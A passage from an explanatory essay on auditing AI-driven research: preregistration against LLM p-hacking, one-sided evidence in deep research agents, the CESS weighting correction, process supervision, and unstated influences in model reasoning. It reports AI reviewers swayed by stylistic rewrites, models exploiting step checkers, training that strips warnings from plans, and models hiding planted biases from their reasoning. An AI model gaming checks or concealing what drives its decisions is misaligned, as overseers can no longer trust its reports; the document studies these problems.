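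In the main test, ProbeAudit certified 48.1% of 1,920 decisions as having a score within 10% of the best available. None of those certificates proved wrong when Guo compared them with separate data. ProbeAudit did less well in a later test, where one selection method deliberately chose the experiments that looked least useful. It contradicted only 121 of that method's 960 choices and left all the choices of the two sensible methods unresolved. It lost statistical power mainly because it had to correct for the many comparisons between experiments.

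Guo tested only fixed scripts as selection methods, so the study doesn't show how a language model would behave under the same rules. A supported choice can still be poor if the declared measure is wrong. On one noisy dataset, choosing by the spread of predictions found the planted fault in 84.3% of cases, while another standard measure found it in 92.3%.

Even so, the declaration would help the clinic. If the AI had listed its 20 patient groups, named missed appointments as the outcome and promised to stop at 20 tests, the manager would know which correction to apply before the first result arrived.

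A declaration must also include what result would count as success. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), agents produced an analysis plan, a script and a written conclusion in each run. If such a plan has no rule for drawing a conclusion from the estimates, the agent can reach either conclusion without violating it.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Human researchers often preregister a study, which means filing a dated plan before they collect the data. The plan protects readers because the researchers write it before they can know which analysis will give the result they want.

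That protection disappears when a language model produces the data. Suppose a researcher asks a model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a diet program. The researcher can try 50 prompts in an afternoon for a few dollars, then preregister one that makes the program look effective. Anyone who repeats the study with the same model and prompt may well get the same false result.

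Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way around this in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher registers the prompts, settings and analysis, along with a precise description of which future models qualify, then runs the real study on the first qualifying model released afterward. Nobody outside the model's maker could have tuned the prompts against it, because it was not yet available when they were registered.

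They tried the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers assumed none were and counted a prompt setup as "hacked" if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of daily food logs. The later day had fewer calories about half the time, and a setup counted as hacked if the model chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

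In the first task, which covered 20 models and 11 setups, 23 combinations of model and setup produced the false effect. In 17 of those cases (73.9%), the same setup failed to produce it on the next model. In the second task, the setup failed on the next model in 32 of 44 cases (72.7%). Thomas and colleagues also ran a preregistered test, in which six of the seven setups that had worked on the previous model failed on the next one, xAI's Grok 4.20.

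In the food-log task, 44 of the 184 valid combinations (24%) reached the 53% threshold. Combinations that had reached it on one model reached it on the next 27% of the time, close to that baseline, so a past success predicted almost nothing about the next model. The protocol requires this, but it also suggests that many of these "hacks" were luck. A hundred coin flips produce at least 53 heads about 31% of the time, and only two of the 184 combinations reached 59%, the level a conventional significance test would require for 100 pairs.

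The peer-review task provides better evidence that some manipulations carry over from one model to the next. About 12% of all valid combinations reached the threshold, compared with 26% of those whose setup had just worked on the previous model. So waiting for a new model removes much, but not all, of the advantage of tuning a prompt.

Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next qualifying model. In simulations where the food logs contained a real effect, switching to the next model detected the effect about as often as repeating the test on the same model.

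The protocol would not have prevented the clinic's finding about Mondays, because a new model would read the same appointment records, with the same chance pattern among patients over 60. Using new models helps only when the data are the model's own judgments. The clinic should register its analysis and test it on next month's appointments.

Preregistration has a loophole similar to hidden runs, because a researcher could file 20 plans and publish only the one that worked. Readers can catch this only if the registry makes all the plans public. Academic journals have long had a related problem, since they publish positive findings more readily than negative ones.

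### Do these reforms reward the appearance of rigor?

Hullman objects to turning such reforms into automatic tests of quality. Once an AI reviewer rewards preregistration or robustness, authors will put more effort into those and less into things that are harder to check, such as better theories or measurements that capture what they are meant to. An AI system trained to get its papers accepted could make the same shift faster.

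*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues against automated reviewing until the systems can resist gaming. It found that AI reviewers scored a paper 0.45 points higher after a language model rewrote it, changing only its style. Hullman doubts that any reviewer relying on measurable signals will ever be able to resist this kind of gaming.

These signals can also mislead. One popular reform is the multiverse analysis, which reports the results of every reasonable way to analyze the data. A claim that holds in 90 of 100 versions is not necessarily 90% likely to be true, because the versions are not a random sample and could all share the same flawed dataset. For instance, leaked test data can make a worthless method win in every version.

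Hullman similarly argues against compulsory preregistration, because it penalizes exploratory work and because choosing an analysis after seeing the data does not automatically invalidate the result. Validity depends on whether the calculation accounts for how the researcher arrived at the analysis, including choices that depended on the data.

Requiring the log supports Hullman's own standard, because nobody can account for a search without knowing what it involved. If an AI tested 20 groups and reported one, the reader needs to know that it tested 20 to interpret the p-value, whether or not the AI planned the tests beforehand.

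Hullman also distinguishes checking a paper's integrity, meaning whether it is what it claims to be, from trying to measure its scientific value. The number of analyses an AI ran is a fact about the paper, like whether its citations exist. A journal can require an author to disclose that number without scoring papers higher for having fewer analyses. The objection is much stronger against a journal that ranks papers by how many robustness checks they pass, or rejects every study without a registered plan.

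Disclosure adds work, because someone has to read what is disclosed. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals, in which only 14% had a review that mentioned looking at the preregistration. Hullman accepts that an AI could usefully compare each plan with the finished paper and list the differences. An editor would still have to decide whether a change was a sensible correction or a search for a better result.

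## Can a report with correct citations still rest on one-sided evidence?

Even an AI that runs no experiments can present one-sided evidence, because it chooses what to read. A deep research agent is an AI system that searches the web and writes a long report with citations. Suppose the clinic's manager asks one whether reminder apps reduce missed appointments. The report cites eight studies, describes each accurately and concludes that the apps work. Twelve other studies found no benefit, but the agent never opened them.

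Checking the citations would not reveal one-sided evidence. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cited source can support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Checking claims against the wider literature is hard even for specialists. When PhD-level experts checked reports in their own fields, they judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims correctly.

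In practice, well-sourced answers can also be one-sided. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial systems on 168 debate questions in August 2025. GPT-5's deep research mode had the best sourcing, and its listed sources supported 87.5% of its relevant statements. Yet 54.7% of its answers to the debate questions were one-sided, meaning they lacked either arguments for or arguments against. The worst system gave one-sided answers 94.8% of the time. Some of this may come from the questions, since one asked why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. An agent could read both sides and still write the answer that the question's wording suggests.

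### How one finding leads to the next

A deep research agent writes a query, opens some of the results, and uses what it reads to write the next query. It also decides when to stop, as Microsoft explains in its description of search by reasoning models. In the clinic's case, an early study that found benefits from reminder apps might lead the agent to search for "benefits of reminder apps", find three other favorable studies, and conclude that it has enough evidence.

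Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how much the first search result affects an agent's answer. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that no model could already know the answers. The first page of search results always contained one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and only their order changed. Putting the wrong one first made nine of ten models significantly more likely to give the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the relevant documents at once, order had a detectable effect on only one of them. However, the need to search was not the only difference between the two setups, because agents that searched had only three actions and might never see some of the documents.

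A user's guess can also bias the search. When the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 points, and its searches were 55.5 points less likely to find any document contradicting the guess. The change in search results may be partly because queries that repeat the suggested name tend to find documents containing it. Claude Opus 5 and two Sonnet models showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

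Telling agents to look for contrary evidence had mixed results. Qwen3-Next's accuracy rose by 23 points, but MiniMax M2.5's fell by 10.5 points even though it opened contrary documents more often.

These documents were only about 18 words long, so real searches may behave differently. But early mistakes also matter on harder tasks. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, to the agent's early choice of direction, but only about 6% on another benchmark, GAIA. They had the agent list several hypotheses, search separately for evidence on each, and compare the results before choosing. This raised one model's accuracy on a small version of BrowseComp from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer reached 58.3%, so most of the gain may come from searching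 more than once.

A research agent also needs a rule for when to stop gathering evidence. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) lists premature stopping among the recurring failures of deep research systems and has the agent define, before each step, what would count as enough evidence. Such a rule could require the clinic's agent to search for studies that found no benefit before it writes a conclusion.

### Weighting documents by their chance of being read

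These remedies are meant to improve the search. Another approach is to correct for a skewed search afterwards, using what survey statisticians call inverse probability weighting. A document that the agent was unlikely to open gets more weight when the agent does open it, because it stands in for similar documents that the agent usually misses.

Suppose only four studies of reminder apps exist. Two support the claim that the apps work and score +1, and two oppose it and score −1, so the true average is 0. The agent opens one study, with these probabilities:

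| Study | Score | Chance of being opened | Score ÷ (4 × chance) | Weighted score × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.4 | +0.625 | +0.25 |
| B | +1 | 0.4 | +0.625 | +0.25 |
| C | −1 | 0.1 | −2.5 | −0.25 |
| D | −1 | 0.1 | −2.5 | −0.25 |

Without weighting, the expected score is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6, which makes the evidence look favorable. Dividing each score by four times its probability gives an expected score of 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, which is the true average.

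The weighting works on average but not in any single search. One search gives either 0.625 or −2.5, which is outside the scale, and the typical error is 1.0 with or without the weights. Over 100 independent searches, the unweighted average would be close to 0.6, while the weighted average would typically be within about 0.13 of zero.

### The steps of CESS

A clinic that asks for one report has only one search to work with. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a separate group from Xiao and Yu) adapts the weighting to that situation with a method called Causal Evidence Selection Correction, or CESS.

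The auditor first fixes a candidate pool, the set of documents that count as available evidence. Each document has a score from −1 to +1 for how far it supports one side, and CESS estimates the pool's average score. The auditor learns a document's actual score only if the agent opens it.

Next, a statistical model predicts the score of every document in the pool from information available before the search, such as its title. The average of these predictions is a first estimate, and it covers documents that the agent never opens. CESS then uses the opened documents to correct it:

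raw estimate = average prediction + (1 ÷ K) × sum over rounds of [(score − prediction) ÷ (N × chance of opening the document × chance of reaching that round)]

Here N is the number of documents in the pool and K is the maximum number of rounds. The agent opens one document per round. The last term corrects for the chance that the agent stops early. If the agent had a 50% chance of continuing after its first document, the second document counts double to make up for the searches that would have ended before reaching it.

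Using the prediction makes the estimate vary less from search to search. Suppose the model predicts +0.5 for studies A and B and −0.5 for C and D. The average prediction is 0, so a search that opens A now gives an estimate of 0 + 0.5 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 0.31, and one that opens C gives −1.25. Both estimates are half as far from the truth as they were without the prediction.

The raw estimate stays unbiased even when the prediction is bad. If the model predicts +0.5 for all four studies, opening A or B gives an estimate of about 0.81, and opening C or D gives −3.25. The long-run average is still the correct value, 0.8 × 0.8125 − 0.2 × 3.25 = 0, but individual estimates vary much more.

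Xiao and colleagues prove that the raw estimate is right on average if the recorded probabilities are correct and the agent has some chance of opening each document and reaching each round. The final step, called shrinkage, gives up part of that guarantee to make the estimate more stable. CESS keeps only a fraction of the correction, about 55% in one experiment and 50% in another, and limits the result to between −1 and +1. The estimate therefore depends partly on how good the predictions are. With the bad prediction of +0.5 and half the correction, for example, the result would average 0.25 instead of 0 before the limits are applied.

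### Documents that the agent cannot reach

Weighting cannot correct for a document that the agent has no chance of opening, because the agent never reads it and the formula would divide by zero. A paywall could reduce that chance to zero. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* discusses a suggestion by Poe and Dryer that paywalls explain why AI-written literature reviews contain few articles from the mid-1990s to the early 2020s.

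For such cases, CESS gives an interval. Suppose the agent can't reach a quarter of the pool, and the reachable documents have an average score of 0.4. The unreachable ones could all score −1 or all score +1:

lowest possible average = 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.05

highest possible average = 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.55

The true average lies between the two. Here the auditor can still conclude that the pool leans toward the claim. If more than about 29% of the documents were out of reach, the interval would include zero and the direction would be uncertain. The calculation treats 0.4 as known, but in practice the auditor has to estimate it.

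Xiao and colleagues report that the interval contained the true value in all 16,000 simulated cases. But the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average, so a typical interval covered about 96% of the scale. An interval that wide is almost certain to contain the true value, and an auditor learns very little from it.

### Does the correction work?

The main experiment used 200 questions from MS2, a collection of medical systematic reviews, with a pool of about 16 studies per question. Two language models each opened four studies per search. The researchers put either the supporting or the opposing studies first. They measured how far each estimate was from the pool's true average and how much it changed when the order was reversed.

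The second experiment used Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, on 36 debatable claims. It covers 216 searches, and the main results use the first two documents from each. Lower numbers are better throughout:

| Estimate | MS2: error | MS2: change with order | Public agent: error | Public agent: change with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
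| Predictions only | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

CESS reduced the error by 9.2% on MS2 and 60.1% with the public agent, compared with averaging the documents read. It also reduced the effect of document order by 39.4% and 87.2%, respectively.

The 60.1% reduction in error is only slightly larger than the 58.0% from predictions alone, which ignore everything the agent read. With only two documents per search, the average of what the agent read was a very poor estimate, and almost any sensible alternative would have beaten it. On MS2, where predictions alone did worse than averaging what the agent read, combining the two gave a modest but real improvement. The unshrunk correction did slightly worse there than no correction, as the four-study example would suggest for a short search.

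A longer test of up to ten rounds showed more clearly that the recorded probabilities made the estimate much less sensitive to document order, but no more accurate. When the researchers replaced the probabilities of opening each document with equal ones, the error barely changed, from 0.310 to 0.307, but the change in the estimate with document order rose from 0.161 to 0.435.

A crude alternative had a lower error in that test, 0.243. It took the average of the documents read and moved it three quarters of the way toward the typical answer on other questions. This rule would work poorly for auditing because it moves every estimate toward the same answer, even on questions where the evidence is unusual.

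Shrinking any estimate toward a fixed value makes it less sensitive to order, so Xiao and colleagues also compared CESS with plain shrinkage in 28 settings. When both had the same error, CESS was less sensitive to order in 10 settings, with no clear difference in the other 18. When both had the same sensitivity, CESS had a higher error in 10 settings and a lower one in 3. An auditor who mainly worries that search rankings sway the agent has some reason to use CESS, but a good prediction model may be just as accurate.

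### Correcting a bias and finding its cause

Suppose CESS shows that the clinic's agent read an unusually favorable set of studies, and the manager wants to know whether the search engine's ranking was responsible. Xiao and colleagues prove that the manager can't find out by running CESS on searches with two different rankings and comparing the results.

In the four-study example, the studies the agent reads have an expected score of 0.6 if the ranking favors A and B, and −0.6 if it favors C and D. Switching the ranking therefore changes the expected score by 1.2 points. Both searches drew on the same four studies, so a correct adjustment turns both results into 0 and leaves no difference between them. A more accurate adjustment therefore removes more of the effect that the manager wants to measure.

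Measuring the effect of letting the agent choose documents requires changing the search and comparing what the agent reads. In 4,800 searches, the researchers had either the agent or a random draw with equal odds choose the documents, and either let the agent stop freely or required it to finish ten rounds. Differences between CESS estimates were only weakly related to the measured effect of letting the agent choose, with rank correlations of 0.24 and 0.27 for the two models (1 would mean identical rankings).

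The effect of the agent's choices on a given question was fairly repeatable, with a reliability of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect. The reliability for the effect of its stopping decisions was only about 0.10, so three repeats were evidently too few to measure that effect on any particular question.

### Who records the probabilities?

CESS needs the probability of every choice the agent made, including its choice to open each page. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, says the output lists each search, each page opened and each search within a page. OpenAI's newer web search guide, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra in an example, lists the same actions. Developers can also request the sources consulted and the probabilities of the words in the model's message, but not the probability of opening a page. An auditor can therefore see what the agent read but can't calculate the weights.

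An auditor could try to estimate the probabilities by restarting the agent from the same point many times, if the provider allowed it. But rare choices, which get the largest weights, are the hardest to estimate. If the agent opens a page in one of 100 restarts, the estimate is 1%, but the true probability could plausibly be from about 0.03% to 5%, so the weight could be about five times too large or more than thirty times too small.

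Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the public agent's search tool. Their version drew documents at random from a fixed collection, with known probabilities that gave every document at least a small chance of being selected. An organization that runs agents on its own files could do something similar, since OpenAI lets developers connect their own search tool. The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to read a document it would not have picked. On the open web, where a search engine may show the same ten pages every time, most documents would have no chance of being selected, and the auditor's interval would be very wide.

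### Who chooses the pool?

The target of CESS is the average of a particular pool, so its result is only as good as that pool. If the clinic's agent assembles the pool through its own searches, the pool will probably have the same tilt as the report. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) compares two reviews of food systems research written by the same language model, one based on papers the model selected and the other on papers researchers selected. The researchers, who knew the field, described the first as "mainstream, technocratic, politically neutral". People who select studies also have preferences, so the auditor should write down the rules for including a study before seeing the report.

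The auditor also has to decide how much weight to give each document. Xiao and colleagues weight all documents equally, so a trial with 40 patients counts as much as one with 4,000, and a trial reported in five papers counts five times. Their method allows other weights if the auditor sets them in advance.

An AI can score all 16 studies in minutes, so estimating the average of such a small, well-defined pool may be unnecessary. CESS makes more sense when a pool contains hundreds of long documents or when an expert has to score each one by hand.

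### When the published evidence is itself skewed

Even a complete set of published studies may be one-sided, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. This publication bias resembles an AI's selective reporting of its own experiments, but arises across a whole field. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a case in which 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, compared with 48% of those with negative results.

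Psychology shows a similar pattern. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, against 44% of Registered Reports, which journals commit to publishing whatever the results. Researchers may choose that format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap. Two broader comparisons in *Preregistration in practice* found smaller gaps between ordinary and preregistered studies, 79% against 64% and 66% against 48%.

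Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that AI systems that do research will inherit this bias and spread it faster than people can correct it. Chauhan defines a "null result gap":

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that hold up

For psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at about 92% and the second at 36%, the proportion of 100 studies that succeeded when other researchers repeated them. The gap is 56 percentage points, which Chauhan acknowledges is a rough figure. A failed repeat also doesn't prove that the original finding was false.

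An agent's search may widen the gap, because a query about a hypothesis tends to resemble the abstracts that support it more than records of failed tests. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves a person with less of it. Many early papers supported the theory, but a large study across several laboratories found little evidence for it. An agent that retrieves only the early papers could cite them all accurately and still propose a research program built on the theory. Chauhan estimates that retrieval, writing and automated review together multiply the original distortion by 2.18, but that number is the product of three assumed factors (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2), and nobody has measured it in a working system.

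CESS cannot correct for unpublished studies missing from the pool. Suppose researchers run 100 trials of a drug, and half favor it. At the antidepressant publication rates, 49 of the 50 favorable trials and 24 of the 50 unfavorable ones would be published. If each favorable trial scores 1 and each unfavorable trial scores −1, the average for all 100 trials is 0, but the average for the 73 published trials is (49 − 24) ÷ 73 ≈ 0.34. An agent that read a representative sample of the published trials would pass the audit and still report that the drug probably works.

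Chauhan proposes databases of failed and negative studies that AI systems can search, and disclosure of how much of a system's literature consists of such results. Even a public register of trials would help, because it shows how many trials are missing when their results are unavailable. The auditor can put all 100 registered trials in the pool and treat the 27 unpublished ones as unreachable. The interval then runs from 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02 to 0.25 + 0.27 = 0.52. It includes the true value of 0, so the manager would know that the published trials alone can't settle the question. Most fields have no such register, and without a count of the missing studies the auditor can't calculate the interval.

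## Does supervising an AI's reasoning reveal what it left out?

Most AI systems don't record the probabilities needed to weight documents, but many leave a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. If a model considered the fourth supplier and dropped it after a hasty comparison, that comparison may appear in the reasoning, where a reviewer could catch it.

### How a step checker works

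Outcome supervision rates only the final result of an AI's work, while process supervision rates each step. In mathematics, a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and outcome supervision would still reward it.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a model to check steps. They had a version of GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions to difficult math problems, and people labeled each step positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels. A reward model, which scores other models' work, then learned to predict the probability that each step is correct. It scores a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities:

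solution score = product of the step probabilities

A solution whose three steps get 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores about 0.41, so one doubtful step is enough to sink it.

The researchers had the generator write many solutions to each problem and picked the one the checker scored highest, which was correct for 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 newer exam questions in math and science, the step checker's choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Those two models had different training data, but step checking also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions.

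Long proofs are still difficult to check. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 proofs, using labels based on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. Four commercial models (GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of Claude) labeled every step correctly in 71.7% to 80.3% of the proofs. In one set of runs, all four got the same 26 proofs wrong, so a second model's opinion would not have helped with those. But some of the 26 may be errors in the labels. Claude Opus 5 audited a sample from the wider collection, and in each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps labeled faulty to be sound.

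Checking is easier with a reference solution, but few plans come with one. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked solutions to math problems against reference solutions. It identified the exact first wrong step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and found no error in 97 of 100 correct ones.

### A valid plan with a better first step missing

Suppose 600 patients are waiting for a check-up, and the clinic asks an AI how to clear the backlog. The AI writes a three-step plan:

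1. Open on Saturdays, when the clinic can see 30 patients a day.
2. Seeing 600 patients at that rate takes 600 ÷ 30 = 20 Saturdays.
3. Each Saturday costs $1,500 in staff time, so the total is $30,000.

The clinic can open on Saturdays, and both calculations are right. A step checker might give the steps probabilities of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99, for a score of about 0.95.

The plan doesn't include phoning the patients first to ask who still needs a check-up. Suppose the calls would cost $1,000 and show that 240 people have moved away or gone elsewhere. The other 360 would need 12 Saturdays, so the whole job would cost $19,000 instead of $30,000. The step checker scores only the steps it is given, so leaving out the calls doesn't lower the original plan's score.

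The checker might even score the worse plan higher if it were given both. Adding the phone calls as a first step with a probability of 0.97 lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.92, because every extra step is another chance of an error. Multiplying probabilities therefore favors short plans when the steps are about equally reliable.

People who label steps can do a little better. Lightman and colleagues let labelers mark a step neutral if it was valid but a poor suggestion. A labeler who knows that waiting lists go out of date might mark the Saturday step neutral, but only if they think of the phone calls.

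Some omissions, like the missing requirements in code, do make a step invalid. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues count missing cases as a type of mathematical error. An example would be a proof about all whole numbers that covers only the even ones. But the clinic's request doesn't specify which first steps a plan has to consider.

Looking at the whole plan doesn't solve this problem either. *GPRM* (2026) describes a checker that tests whether each step is correct, whether later steps use it reasonably, and whether it still serves the goal. All three Saturday steps would pass. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a mistake can look plausible until a later step exposes it, so they also check each step against the one that follows. That would help if a later step in the clinic's plan contradicted the figure of 600 patients, but none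 does.

### Feedback reaches only what the model tries

A step checker is more useful when it has alternatives to compare. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a checker chose among several actions at each step of an agent's work. Increasing the number of actions from one to nine raised the success rate on TauBench, a set of agent tasks, from 48.7% to 55.7%. For the clinic's plan, such a checker might choose the phone calls over the Saturday opening, but only if the generator proposed both.

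For an option with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent attempts is:

chance of appearing = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts | Option with probability 0.1 | Option with probability 0.01 | Option with probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The same limit applies to training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes a batch of answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the batch's average more likely. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used batches of eight. An excellent plan that the model writes once in 1,000 answers on average would be missing from more than 99% of such batches, and the checker can't reward a plan that the model didn't write.

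Training can also make a rare option rarer without anyone rating it. Suppose the Saturday plan has a probability of 0.6 and the plan that starts with phone calls has one of 0.001. If training raises the Saturday plan to 0.9 and the probabilities of all other plans shrink in proportion, the phone plan falls to 0.00025. Its chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts drops from 6% to under 2%.

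This calculation makes the limit look stricter than it is because it covers only one request. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on 32,000 proofs with eight responses each, or 256,000 responses. A general habit with a probability of 0.001, such as checking whether a list is up to date, would appear about 256 times in that many responses. Rewarding it there could make it more likely in the clinic's plan too. If developers know which approach is missing, they can also write examples of it for the model to learn from.

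### How outcomes get back into step-based training

Process supervision is supposed to reward good reasoning whatever the result, but people often choose which reasoning traces to use based on how they ended. Lightman and colleagues first trained their generator on solutions that had reached the right answer, though only to teach it the format. For labeling, they favored solutions that looked convincing but reached a wrong answer, because those were the most useful for training the checker.

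With plans, selecting by outcome can teach a model to leave things out. Suppose half of an AI's reasoning traces mention that a cheaper alternative may exist. Managers approve 30% of the plans with such a warning and 60% of the plans without one. The developer keeps only the approved plans, checks that every reasoning step in them is valid, and trains the model on them:

share of kept traces with a warning = (0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/3

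If the retrained model reproduces that share and the developer repeats the process, the share falls to 20%. Choosing traces by approval was enough to remove most of the warnings, even though no labeler marked one down.

Step labels can also come from outcomes. *SCI-PRM* (2026) counts a step as good only if continuations from it consistently reach the right final answer. This saves human labor, but it amounts to training a value model, which predicts how well the work will turn out from a given point, as *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) notes of a similar method. The label then depends on what the AI usually does next. If the AI rarely schedules the remaining patients correctly after the phone calls, the calls get a bad label even though they are the better first step.

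Developers may have little choice but to judge agents by outcomes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that, unlike a step in a math problem, a single action by an agent often isn't clearly right or wrong, so it has to be valued by its eventual outcome. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outcomes even to train the checker, rewarding it only for correctly predicting whether the final answer is right. This can still improve the checker's judgment of steps, since finding a bad step helps it predict a wrong answer. But the reward gives the checker no reason to look for a better plan when the one it is checking succeeds.

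Human labels don't remove the pressure entirely. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against a step checker can learn to exploit the checker's flaws. The model's reasoning may then score well without being any better.

### Influences that the reasoning never mentions

Reasoning text can also leave out what changed a decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes an automated search for such influences in three tasks: screening job applicants, approving loans and admitting students. In each task, the model makes a yes-or-no decision and explains its reasoning.

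The search starts by sorting the applications into ten groups of similar ones and taking three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, but not the tested model's answers, and proposes concepts that might affect decisions, such as gender or a formal writing style. For each concept, an AI then writes two versions of many applications, one that makes the concept more prominent and one that removes or reduces it. CrowdStrike used the same kind of counterfactual test on code, but here an AI chooses what to vary. Another AI check removed 42% of the candidate concepts because their two versions also differed in other ways.

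The researchers then apply McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the decision flipped. If a concept has no effect, flips in each direction should be about equally common. With b flips in one direction and c in the other:

test statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

In one finding, across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 decisions. The reported p-value, about 0.0000009, implies that the decision differed between versions in roughly 350 applications, with about 220 favoring the minority religion and 130 going against it. These counts give a test statistic of (220 − 130)² ÷ 350 ≈ 23. A value above 10.8 would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

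The search divides the 5% threshold by the number of concepts it tests, using the same Bonferroni correction applied earlier to CrowdStrike's comparisons. The religion result would pass even if the researchers had tested 50,000 concepts.

In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, Claude rejected one version, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed them. Neither explanation mentioned religion. A reviewer who read only one of them would probably find it reasonable. Across all the flipped loan decisions, the model cited religion as a reason in 12.4%.

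The researchers treat a concept as mentioned if the model cites it in more than 30% of the flipped decisions. Dismissing the concept as irrelevant counts as citing it, but just repeating a fact from the application doesn't. An AI judge decides whether the model cited the concept. The judge agreed with human annotators on 84% of a sample of 100, and most of its errors were mentions that the humans didn't see.

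All seven models in the study had influences that they rarely mentioned. The table gives the largest such effect for each model, in percentage points:

| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.3 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.1 | 2.1 | none found |
| QwQ-32B | 5.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
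| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The gender effects all favored women, and the race and ethnicity effects all favored minorities. The two Gemma models and Gemini also approved more loans when the application suggested good English. About a third of the effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is surprising because they passed a stricter test. This is possibly because the intervals ignore the pairing of the applications.

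These influences may still have affected Grok's admissions decisions, even though its cell is empty. Grok often discussed applicants' demographics, so the search dropped 87% of the candidate concepts in that task before testing them. An auditor who wants to know what affects the decisions, whether or not the model mentions it, should test those concepts too. The 30% threshold would also exclude a concept that the model cites in 35% of flipped decisions, even though the model omits it from the other 65%.

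The researchers tested how many hidden influences the method catches by instructing a model to favor or disfavor certain applicants and keep this out of its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 planted biases. It also correctly excluded all 40 cases in which the model stated the bias openly.

However, the search can't find an influence that nobody proposes. An AI writes the list of concepts after reading 30 applications, and it can leave some out. When the researchers repeated the loan search five times on one model, they found a gender effect every time but an English proficiency effect only four times. People can add their own concepts, and the clinic's receptionist might suggest some that an AI would miss.

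The method also works for less structured tasks if the auditor replaces the yes-or-no decision with something countable. The buyer could mention a large company in some requests and a small one in others, then count how often the fourth supplier appears on the shortlist in each case. A difference would show that company size affects whether the supplier is left out, even if size never comes up in the reasoning.

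### Can internal activity show an unwritten option?

A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, before it writes each word. Researchers can sometimes tell from these what the model is about to write. In 2025, Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The researchers found activations for "rabbit" before the model began the second line. When they suppressed these activations, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

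*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 with a different method. One model describes activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate.

The description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" several times. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house", converted the edited description back into numbers, and used the difference to alter the model's activity. The rhyme changed about half the time.

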